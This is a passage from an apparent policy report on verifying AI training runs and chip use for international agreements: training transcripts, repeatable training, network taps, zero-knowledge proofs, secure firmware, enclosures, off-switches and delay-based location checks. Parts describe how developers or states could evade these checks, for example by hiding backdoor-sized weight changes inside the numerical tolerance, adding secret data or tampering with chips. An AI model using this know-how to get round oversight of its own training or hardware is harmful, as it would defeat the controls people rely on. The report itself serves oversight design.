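The snapshot contains only one shard, so a Prover might invent a different model around it and write a false history for that model. Shavit's intuition, which he does not prove, is that this would probably be just as hard, because the invented parts would need a believable training history of their own and would have to produce the right inputs for the real shard at every step.

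### Numerical noise and data made during training

Two features of modern training weaken all of these checks. The first is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1. But if the chip first adds 1 to −65,504, the total is 0, because the format can't hold −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504.

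AI chips split sums across thousands of small processing units, and different chip models combine the parts differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) ran the same short calculation on two Nvidia chips. The A100 returned the exact answer, 0.0020, while the L40S returned 0. Over many training steps, such differences cause the weights computed on different chip models to diverge.

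The Verifier has to allow for this noise, so a Prover can hide small changes within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect very small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Noise is less of a problem for a rule on the size of training runs, because a Prover would have to falsify much more of the transcript to conceal a large run.

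The second problem is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The answers serve as training data, so the Prover can't commit to them in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend commitments to this case. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrive in large batches, with a new commitment for each batch, but it does not cover reinforcement learning.

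A Verifier might instead regenerate some of the answers, much as Baker and colleagues propose checking inference by re-running a random sample. But a tiny numerical difference can change one word of an answer, and then everything after it. This gap has become more serious since 2023. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes reinforcement learning as increasingly important to the abilities of the most advanced models.

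### Experiments with false transcripts

Choi and colleagues tested how well a Verifier could spot false records of a language model's training. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights from Pythia, an open model family.

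Their protocol strengthens the commitment by calculating the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a number the Prover chooses so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset completely changes the order, so the Prover can't replace a few items and keep the rest of the transcript.

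The main new test uses a side effect of training. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M = average error on unseen text − error on the item being tested

In honest runs, M was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the item, and then slowly declined. A Verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly produced it, which requires running the model but not training it. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training when the Verifier samples 1% of the data, not counting any re-running of suspicious segments.

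They then simulated four kinds of false record:

| False record | How they simulated it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | They switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints | They averaged an early checkpoint and a final model in different proportions | No peak in M at the expected checkpoints, although the error curve looked normal |
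| Undeclared extra data | They added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-running the segment confirmed; M revealed nothing |
| Declared data left out | They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many items with a low rise in M |

The third attack is the most relevant to a rule on dangerous training data, and the low-compute test can't detect it because the Verifier doesn't know what to look for. Re-running part of the training finds it only if the Verifier picks the right segment. A Prover that added a modest amount of secret data to a few segments would escape detection. The Prover might also combine attacks, for example by leaving out some declared data to make room for secret data, so that the weights change by a normal amount.

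The effect behind M was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. The experiment was also tiny by current standards. The GPT-2 run took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token), less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

### Making training exactly repeatable

If a re-run always gave exactly the same weights, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero. One way to get identical weights is to make every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this for common machine-learning operations.

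In September 2026, the company Gensyn published a complete language model trained with RepOps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that they trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s in about four weeks. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and check that the result is identical bit for bit. Besides using RepOps, they had to fix the order in which the chips exchange results and make the order of the data independent of the number of chips.

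The run took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the same estimate. That is several hundred times as much as the GPT-2 experiment, but only about 1/2,600 of the EU's threshold.

Donaghy and colleagues report that exactly repeatable training took about five times as long as normal training with PyTorch, excluding the time for hashing the weights at every step. Based on their figures, it took nearly seven times as long with hashing. They also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic to save time, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers, the repeatable version took almost nine times as long, even without hashing. They expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by doing the hashing on the AI chips themselves.

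Repeatability on one type of chip seems to add much less overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a figure of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. However, they warn that when developers split individual layers across several chips, as they often do for large models, the settings that guarantee identical results can reduce communication speed between the chips by 64–89%.

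Badash and colleagues leave the training unchanged and imitate the chip's arithmetic afterwards. They fed specially chosen numbers into three generations of Nvidia chips to work out how each one rounds and in what order it adds. They then wrote a program that rounds and adds the same way on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every result exactly in their tests, which included multiplying matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The method places essentially no burden on the developer, and the Verifier only needs to know which chip did the work. So far it covers only matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, and an ordinary processor would be far too slow to repeat long segments.

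Repeating training steps exactly can expose even one undeclared example, but only in the steps that somebody repeats. Open-1B's training had 80,957 steps. If one of them were false, a Verifier would have to repeat about 72,900 randomly chosen steps for a 90% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps. This can work if a model's data and weights are public, but not if the owner wants to keep them secret.

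### The trusted cluster

For secret models, Shavit proposes doing the re-runs on a "trusted cluster", the isolated chips that both sides trust. The Prover, which has so far reported only hashes of its transcript, loads the transcript itself into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only whether the checks succeeded. The Verifier can then use the cluster to check whether the training complied with the rules. Scher and Thiergart expect that re-running parts of the training in such a cluster could verify practically every property of a training run.

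The cluster might have to be large. For the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example, 45 segments out of 10,000 are 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 870 H100s running at full speed could repeat in thirty days. If the run were divided into 1,000 segments instead, the Verifier would need about 8,700 H100s to repeat 45 of them in the same time.

The chips must also be able to reproduce the Prover's results, which may be impossible if the Prover trains on its own unusual hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could repeat a segment in its own data centre and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The Verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the two sides would repeat the process until a segment was small enough for the Verifier to check. Shavit similarly proposes asking the Prover for extra details that it could only calculate from a true transcript. A neutral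 cluster would still have to confirm some of the answers, but it could be much smaller.

A domestic regulator could buy the chips and supervise the cluster itself, but two rival states would first have to agree on whose chips to trust.

### Network taps

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that does not need chips that both states trust. The design collects evidence from the cables between the servers instead of from the AI chips.

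A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable and hashes the copy. The Verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover loads the matching data into an isolated room of computers. The computers repeat the work and check whether it would have produced the recorded traffic. Only a result in a format both sides have agreed on leaves the room.

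Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because each can supply its own devices, which do the same calculations and compare results. The Prover also gets a copy of everything a tap sends out, so it would notice any leak of its data. If the Prover switched off a tap, the Verifier would notice that hashes were missing.

The draft relies heavily on physical security instead. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the site continuously, and inspectors would have to check the cables. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also work with existing chips and take weeks or months to install. These are design goals, and the draft reports no tests of a complete system.

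Even a working system would sometimes raise false alarms. A hash can fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Cheating would become safer if states dismissed every mismatch as a fault, but treating every fault as a violation could destroy the treaty. Cankaya therefore wants states to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch.

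### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the trusted cluster. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, existing systems can't yet do this for complete training runs because they try to prove every operation in a step and can only handle exact arithmetic. Developers therefore have to convert the model to a different number format first, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

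The paper's own design generates proofs for only a random sample of the operations and works with the number formats the chip actually uses. Before training, the owner publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the chips hash some of the intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers. The Verifier can then challenge any step. The owner loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof program. The Verifier sees only the program's proof that the results match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

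Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would cost the owner $2–10 million for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. Most of that would pay for making the training repeatable, and the estimate doesn't include producing the proofs. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, but if the Verifier could challenge any step of the run, the owner would have to keep the weights from every step or be able to recreate them exactly.

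Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept that owners could deploy is about three years away. They list thirteen unsolved problems and have not yet measured whether the design would meet its targets. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several of today's leading models.

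### Maturity, cost and trust

| Method | State of development in 2026 | Cost to the owner | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots and a trusted cluster | Transcript checks tested on small models; no public prototype of the snapshots | Pauses and storage; re-running 45 segments adds 0.45–4.5% of the original computation, whoever pays | The firmware and the cluster's chips |
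| Network taps with re-computation | Working draft of a design | Goal of less than 10%, ideally 1%, of the hardware's cost | Guards and inspections; each side's own devices |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working proofs for single steps of fine-tuning; a design for full runs | Estimated at 2–10% of the training budget, plus the proofs | The proof program, and the taps or network cards that record the traffic |

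The figures aren't directly comparable, since only the one for re-running, in the first row, comes from a calculation, and the others are goals or estimates for systems that nobody has built.

A government that trusts the chipmaker and can demand a company's records has little need for the more elaborate designs. Rival states have more reason to prefer taps, because each can build its own. But taps between servers can't record traffic on the fast links inside a server, where much of the communication takes place. Snapshots don't depend on network traffic, because they come directly from the chip's memory. Zero-knowledge proofs would not solve the problem with taps, because the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also relies on taps or specially secured network cards to show that the hashes belong to a real training run.

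All three methods require somebody to repeat part of the training, so making training easier to repeat would help whichever method governments chose. Developers could start working on this without waiting for a treaty or new chips.

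## Can firmware be trusted when the owner controls the hardware?

A weight snapshot is only as reliable as the firmware that takes it. The chipmaker signs that firmware, but the chip sits in the owner's building for years, and the owner can work on it with any specialists and equipment they can afford. Current AI chips are good at rejecting altered firmware files but have much less protection against an owner who opens the server and tampers with the hardware.

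### The chain of trust

A chip can't check its firmware with software that the owner could also have replaced. The check has to start from something permanent, the hardware root of trust. This is a small circuit with fixed code and with keys that the manufacturer writes into the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the owner can't substitute its own key and then sign its own firmware. Every later check depends on this one:

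1. When the chip powers on, the root of trust reads the first piece of firmware and checks the chipmaker's signature with the fused key.
2. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a minimum held in secure memory. If the number is too low, the chip refuses the firmware even though the signature is genuine. This is rollback protection.
3. The approved firmware starts and checks the next piece in the same way, until the whole chip is running.
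4. For remote attestation, the chip signs a record of what it has loaded, and the Verifier compares this with the firmware it expected.

Rollback protection doesn't make an owner install a new version. An owner could spend months running firmware that has no logging, then update it just before an inspection. Shavit therefore suggests requiring chips to attest at an earlier date that they have the new version.

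Besides secure boot, the H100 has the fused keys and remote attestation, according to Ansari. It also has counters that track FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips, though Nvidia designed these for finding faults and they are accessible through the firmware. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study of hardware guarantees, that some of these processors manage the chip and can reach everything on it, including the memory. Much of the hardware needed to take a snapshot may therefore already exist.

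Another H100 feature, confidential computing, isolates a customer's code and data from the cloud company that runs the machine. At first it covered only work on a single chip. Nvidia advertises encrypted links between chips for the next generation, Blackwell. For the one after that, Rubin, it advertises protection of a whole rack of 72 chips, though a large training run would still span many racks.

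Besides the logging firmware, monitoring would need counters that the owner can't alter and a way to attest to all the chips in a cluster together. Ansari rates attestation built on today's commercial features as near-term, but rates attestation that could withstand a state in possession of the chips as still requiring research and development.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners do with hardware they have bought. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. It said a secure exchange between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

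The following month, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit on the RTX 3060. By August, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on restricted cards. In May 2022, the company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of them. The limit lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

Shavit cites Nvidia's limit on mining as a precedent for his firmware. The limit's failures count against firmware restrictions, although parts of his scheme would avoid its weaknesses. Signatures didn't prevent the first failure, because the faulty driver was Nvidia's own. A chipmaker that accidentally signed firmware without logging would create the same problem, and rollback protection would help only after each chip had installed a newer version. The limit also had to recognise mining from the way a program behaved. Shavit's random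 snapshots don't depend on recognising a forbidden program, unless governments exempt some kinds of computing. Miners had no reason to fear discovery because nobody inspected their cards, whereas owners under Shavit's scheme would have to expect inspections.

### Why Shavit relies on inspection

Chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that in monitoring, the user is the possible attacker. Nvidia developed its security features for the older problem, to let several customers safely share a cloud company's hardware. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, whose 2024 report Ansari summarises, noted that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

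Security researchers have repeatedly found physical weaknesses in commercial chips, and side channels that leak a chip's secrets while it runs. Shavit treats it as common knowledge in the field that an owner with unlimited access can defeat both attestation and the signature check.

He therefore relies on tamper evidence. Most physical attacks leave damage that the owner could hardly hide from an inspector later, especially if the chip's packaging shows whether anyone has opened it. The owner would also have to tamper with nearly every chip in a forbidden run, because any chip left alone would record a true hash.

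In the earlier example of a run on 15,900 chips out of ten million, about 1,450 random inspections would have a 90% chance of including at least one altered chip. For the same chance of detecting tampering, inspectors would need about 2,900 inspections if they recognised it only half the time, and about 14,500 if they recognised it one time in ten. Random inspection can therefore work with imperfect seals, but not with seals that an owner can reliably replace. Petrie and Aarne report that specialists can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. They suggest combining several kinds of seal with cameras, which most data centres already have.

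#### Companies and states

The protection needed depends on who owns the hardware. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for flaws in firmware and software, which secure boot and similar features can address. A company must also worry that its own staff might reveal any tampering, but Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

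Ansari considers it economically implausible that even states, with their specialised laboratories, would alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari sees a weakness planted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Petrie and Aarne are less confident that altering individual chips would be impractical at scale. A state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the problem and turn any method they found into a routine procedure.

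These judgements differ partly because only a secret violator has to hide the damage. Inspections can't deter a state that violates the rules openly. A rule that must hold even after a state expels the inspectors needs hardware that stops working without permission.

### The guarantee processor

A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, moves the monitoring from the AI chip's own firmware to the separate guarantee processor. An AI chip is a huge proprietary design that outsiders can hardly audit. A guarantee processor could be much smaller and slower, and its designers could publish every detail without giving away trade secrets. It would check on the device whether the rules were followed, so the owner's data would stay there and only a signed certificate of compliance would need to leave.

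In Petrie and Aarne's preferred version, the owner's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results. Ideally, it would be as fast as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the chip's work.

The declarations might take up only 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, but 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second. No single guarantee processor could keep the complete record of a large run for long, so the processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves. This method could give the Verifier a continuous account of the computation, whereas a snapshot shows only isolated moments. But it needs much more research than keeping logs for an auditor to read.

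The guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot in the server or replace a part such as the network card. Replacing the server's management module would be easier, but that module doesn't handle the chip's main flow of data, so an owner could more easily feed the processor false readings. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read an AI chip's memory directly, but as of April 2025 its confidential computing mode, which protects an owner's secrets, blocked such access. Unless Nvidia changed this, the guarantee processor couldn't read the chip's memory while that mode was on.

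### The secure enclosure

An owner could bypass the guarantee processor by disconnecting it, so the flexHEG design seals it and the AI chip inside an enclosure. The enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning an inspector can see that somebody has opened it, or tamper-responsive. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and a battery that keeps them running when the power is off. If the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the AI chip.

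A device could also derive its secret key from the electrical properties of its enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change those properties and destroy the key, so the device could no longer sign attestations. This design needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

Sealing a device is much harder in an AI data centre than in a bank, where tamper-responsive modules have long protected cryptographic keys. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must let air or coolant through but keep tools out. AI hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can't repair parts inside a sealed enclosure, so Petrie and Aarne suggest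 including spare chips, which would work better in some network layouts than in others.

O'Gara and colleagues add that even rare false alarms would cause trouble in a large cluster. If each of 16,000 enclosures gave one false alarm per century, the cluster would have one every two or three days. That might be tolerable if a technician responded to each alarm, but it would be expensive if each alarm destroyed a chip.

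In April 2025, four devices from IBM and the company Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they could not estimate what that would cost per device. If a forbidden training run used thousands of chips, that cost would matter more than whether a laboratory could open a single device.

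### The interlock

An owner might try to feed the guarantee processor false readings without breaching the enclosure. The interlock is meant to prevent this by placing the guarantee processor, or a component it can read, on the path that data must take to enter or leave the AI chip. The processor can then check the data directly and rely less on what the chip reports about its own activity. The interlock could also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it, which would let the guarantee processor identify the chips that were working together.

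Interlocks could count the FLOP behind a model, even if thousands of chips had contributed. Each interlock starts with a count of zero for its own chip. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches a table of how many FLOP each chip has contributed. The recipient adds any new chips to its own table and keeps the higher count for any chip in both tables.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, the new total would be 5,000. The table gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the table would take about 30 megabytes.

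A developer could still try to stop at the limit, save the weights and load them into a "new" run as ordinary data. The interlock would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had approved the data or a fixed waiting period had passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten successive runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the waits between them would total more than two years.

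The closer the interlock is to the AI chip, the more data it must handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with about 3% for traffic with neighbouring chips and about 0.5% for traffic with the server and network.

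They consider the network card the most promising place for an interlock, partly because companies other than Nvidia can make one. Amazon already uses its own cards with Nvidia's chips. But the chips inside Nvidia's 72-chip racks communicate over separate links, so an interlock on the network card would cover the traffic between racks, which a large training run needs, but not the traffic within them.

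### Off-switches inside the chip

The most deeply built-in proposal is to make the chip itself depend on permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip, each controlling a simple but necessary function, such as routing data to the left or right. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it won't perform its function.
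2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes on to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can use the licence twice or on another block.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops.

The chip stops when no new licence arrives, so an owner can't keep it running by blocking an "off" signal. The main defence is the number of blocks. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control, because a fault in any part would spoil the chip's results. The blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

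Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight, because good protection against side channels takes extra circuitry. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that unlocks chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

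An off-switch doesn't record what a chip computes, but it would help monitoring if the authority renewed licences only for owners whose records had passed inspection. Petrie and Aarne propose combining licences and inspections in this way for a simpler off-switch that might need only a firmware update. The RAND report describes such a version, which cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance if it has no valid licence. Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. A firmware version would be much quicker to introduce, but it would have the weaknesses of existing firmware.

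### Retrofitting, cost and time

| Design | Can owners add it to existing chips? | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Yes, as a plug-in device or a replacement part | 12–44 person-years to review existing parts and design an open one | 2–4 years for a complete retrofitted system, if integration is easy |
| Secure enclosure | Yes, around a server or rack | 2–10 person-years for a tamper-evident version | 1–3 years for a tamper-evident version; several years for high security |
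| Interlock | Yes, in the network card; not inside the chip or its memory | Encryption equal to 0.5–11% of the chip's computing power, depending on position | 2–4 years as part of a retrofitted system; 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips |
| Built-in off-switches | No | Under 1% of the chip's area; no published price | Years to design and make, and longer to replace older chips |

Petrie and Aarne think an outside research programme could develop a working flexHEG system for $10–100 million, a small sum beside the price of a large data centre. Their estimates for building its parts, including the software that checks the declarations, total roughly 50–90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Equipping every chip would cost much more, and they offer only a rough guide to what owners might accept: 1–2% of the data centre's cost in normal circumstances, 5% if the law required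 it, and 20% if national leaders strongly supported it.

For hardware built into the chip, time is the greater obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once chipmakers begin work, adding it to all leading designs would take 1–4 years, and older chips would take another 2.7–3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced training. Ansari cites a similar total of 5.5–8 years for on-chip mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG systems to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the times in the table make that very unlikely.

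### Where the readiness estimates differ

In their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart gave weight logging a medium rating and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. That looks more optimistic than Ansari's verdict that weight logging still requires research and development, but both would be right if it were, for example, three years from completion. Ansari rated the most advanced publicly documented version, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

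The ratings for flexHEG differ for a similar reason. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years was for designing and testing one version. Ansari gives flexHEG the same rating as proof of training and quotes flexHEG's designers as saying that early versions may have to compromise on security. A device that measures a chip's activity may be ready long before an enclosure that can protect that device from a state. A prototype that monitored power use existed by April 2025, but it is far from the complete design.

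RAND's researchers have focused more on whether the hardware would withstand tampering by its owner. The 2024 report found that existing chips already had useful parts, such as the counters and attestation, but called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chips. Baker and colleagues, in their RAND working paper, use several other sources of evidence so that monitoring doesn't rely on the chips alone. Scher and Thiergart also don't want to depend on perfect chips, and argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready.

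Ansari considers built-in off-switches technically plausible, but Sastry and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". An off-switch has to work even against an owner who no longer cares about being caught. Tamper-evident logging only has to reveal tampering, which is easier, so its more favourable ratings don't indicate how soon an off-switch could be ready.

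### When a state distrusts the chipmaker

All of these designs depend on the signed firmware and the hardware doing what their makers claim. A state acting as Verifier might suspect a back door that switches off the logging, and a state buying foreign chips might fear that the monitoring hardware could spy on its work or sabotage it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of small, unpredictable errors that slow down a rival's research, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. An off-switch would make buyers' fears worse, and Nvidia publicly argues against building such switches into chips.

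Open-source roots of trust would reduce part of this distrust. OpenTitan is a public design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is a public design for a root of trust inside data-centre processors. Experts from any country can study how these designs check signatures and protect keys. Ansari notes that flexHEG's designers recommend basing the guarantee processor on either one.

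Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. They also consider building the guarantee processor from programmable chips, whose regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot. Three processors from different manufacturers could also run the same checks and decide by majority vote. A single dishonest manufacturer then couldn't approve a false record, although a compromised processor might still disrupt the AI chip.

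An open root of trust also covers only a small part of the machine. The rest of the AI chip remains proprietary, and a back door there might give the chip's firmware false information about what is in memory. The interlock would reduce this problem because it can check data entering and leaving the chip without relying on the chip's internal workings. Network taps would reduce it further.

Whoever holds the signing key for an open design can still approve harmful firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if a minimum number of named parties have signed it, for example four governments out of five. No single government could then disable the logging or impose a new restriction. But the same rule would apply to urgent repairs, so two of the five governments could block the fix for a security flaw by refusing to sign.

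## How can a chip show which country it is in?

A chip has to do much less to prove its location than to record what it computes. It only has to hold a secret key and sign short messages with it, as current AI chips already do for remote attestation, and the firmware doesn't have to read the memory or pause any work. Delay-based location verification, the method researchers discuss most, relies on these signatures and on the fact that no message can travel faster than light.

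### From delay to distance

The check relies on a landmark server, a computer whose position the Verifier knows. It works as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
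4. The Verifier converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number ensures that the owner couldn't have prepared the reply beforehand.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum but only about 200 km in optical fibre, according to *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*. Because the message has to go there and back, each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km:

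maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's signed reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A cautious Verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, since radio and satellite links are faster than fibre. The circle would then have a radius of 1,500 km and still exclude Shenzhen. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that arrives within about 13 milliseconds could not have come from there, whatever link the owner used.

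#### Why delay gives only a limit

The chip may be much closer than the 1,000 km that 10 milliseconds allow. If it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, the signal needs only about 3 milliseconds for the round trip on a perfectly straight cable. Cable detours, brief delays at routers and the chip's own work take up the rest. If the chip took 5 milliseconds to produce a signature, this alone would add 500 km to the radius. The Verifier could subtract the signing time, but only the part that the owner couldn't eliminate by using faster equipment.

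All these delays can only make a chip appear farther away than it is. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is in a permitted region, but a slow reply can't prove that it has left. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a badly routed connection. To show that the chip was in Shenzhen, the Verifier would need a very fast reply to a landmark near Shenzhen.

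#### Adding landmarks

More landmarks narrow the area. Suppose a landmark in Bangkok, about 1,400 km from Singapore, gets a reply from the same chip after 13 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,300 km of Bangkok as well as within 1,000 km of Singapore. The two circles overlap over northern and central peninsular Malaysia, southern Thailand and northern Sumatra. The second reply rules out Jakarta and Singapore itself, which were possible after the first but are more than 1,300 km from Bangkok.

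A landmark in Kuala Lumpur would narrow down the chip's location more than either of them. If the chip answered it within 2 milliseconds, the radius would be 200 km, although the circle would still reach the Indonesian coast across the Strait of Malacca. The best place for a landmark is therefore close to the data centre, preferably with a direct connection to the same internet provider.

### A working system and its accuracy

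*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline that draws on interviews with seven university professors, describes how such a network could operate. The network's operator rents servers to use as landmarks from cloud companies in countries that import many AI chips, and places more of them near the borders of restricted countries. Each chip owner has to let the landmarks' messages through its firewall, because data centres normally block such messages from outside. The chip first identifies itself to one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to others near the place where the owner claims the chip is. Each of these landmarks measures the round-trip time to the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, which contains the least accidental delay.

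The operator also calibrates the system, because real traffic usually covers much less than 100 km per millisecond of round trip. Landmarks at known distances from each other measure the delays between them, which shows how far a message normally travels in a given time. In the outline's method, the operator draws a curve above about 95% of the measured distances and uses it as the maximum distance for each delay.

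Calibration makes the circles much smaller, but the limit is no longer a physical one. About one measurement in twenty lies above the curve even when nobody is cheating. An owner could also cheat by using a more direct cable than is normal for the region. Suppose 20 milliseconds normally corresponds to 1,000 km. With a private, nearly straight cable, a chip 1,900 km away could still answer in 20 milliseconds. The calibrated system would wrongly place it within 1,000 km, while the physical limit of 2,000 km would still be correct.

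Researchers have tested calibrated systems on ordinary internet hosts. An experiment in Europe with 80 landmarks reportedly achieved a median error of under 100 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that located hosts within 100 km over much of the area tested, mainly in the United States. That test reportedly used 450 landmarks.

However, Europe and the United States have dense networks, while much of the known smuggling goes through Southeast Asia. In countries with less developed networks, providers sometimes send domestic traffic through another country and back, so two computers in the same city may seem hundreds of kilometres apart. According to the outline, accuracy in the permitted countries still has to be tested in practice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting compulsory location checks, puts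 the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) but gives no data. Scher and Thiergart rated the method's feasibility as high and its precision as relatively low.

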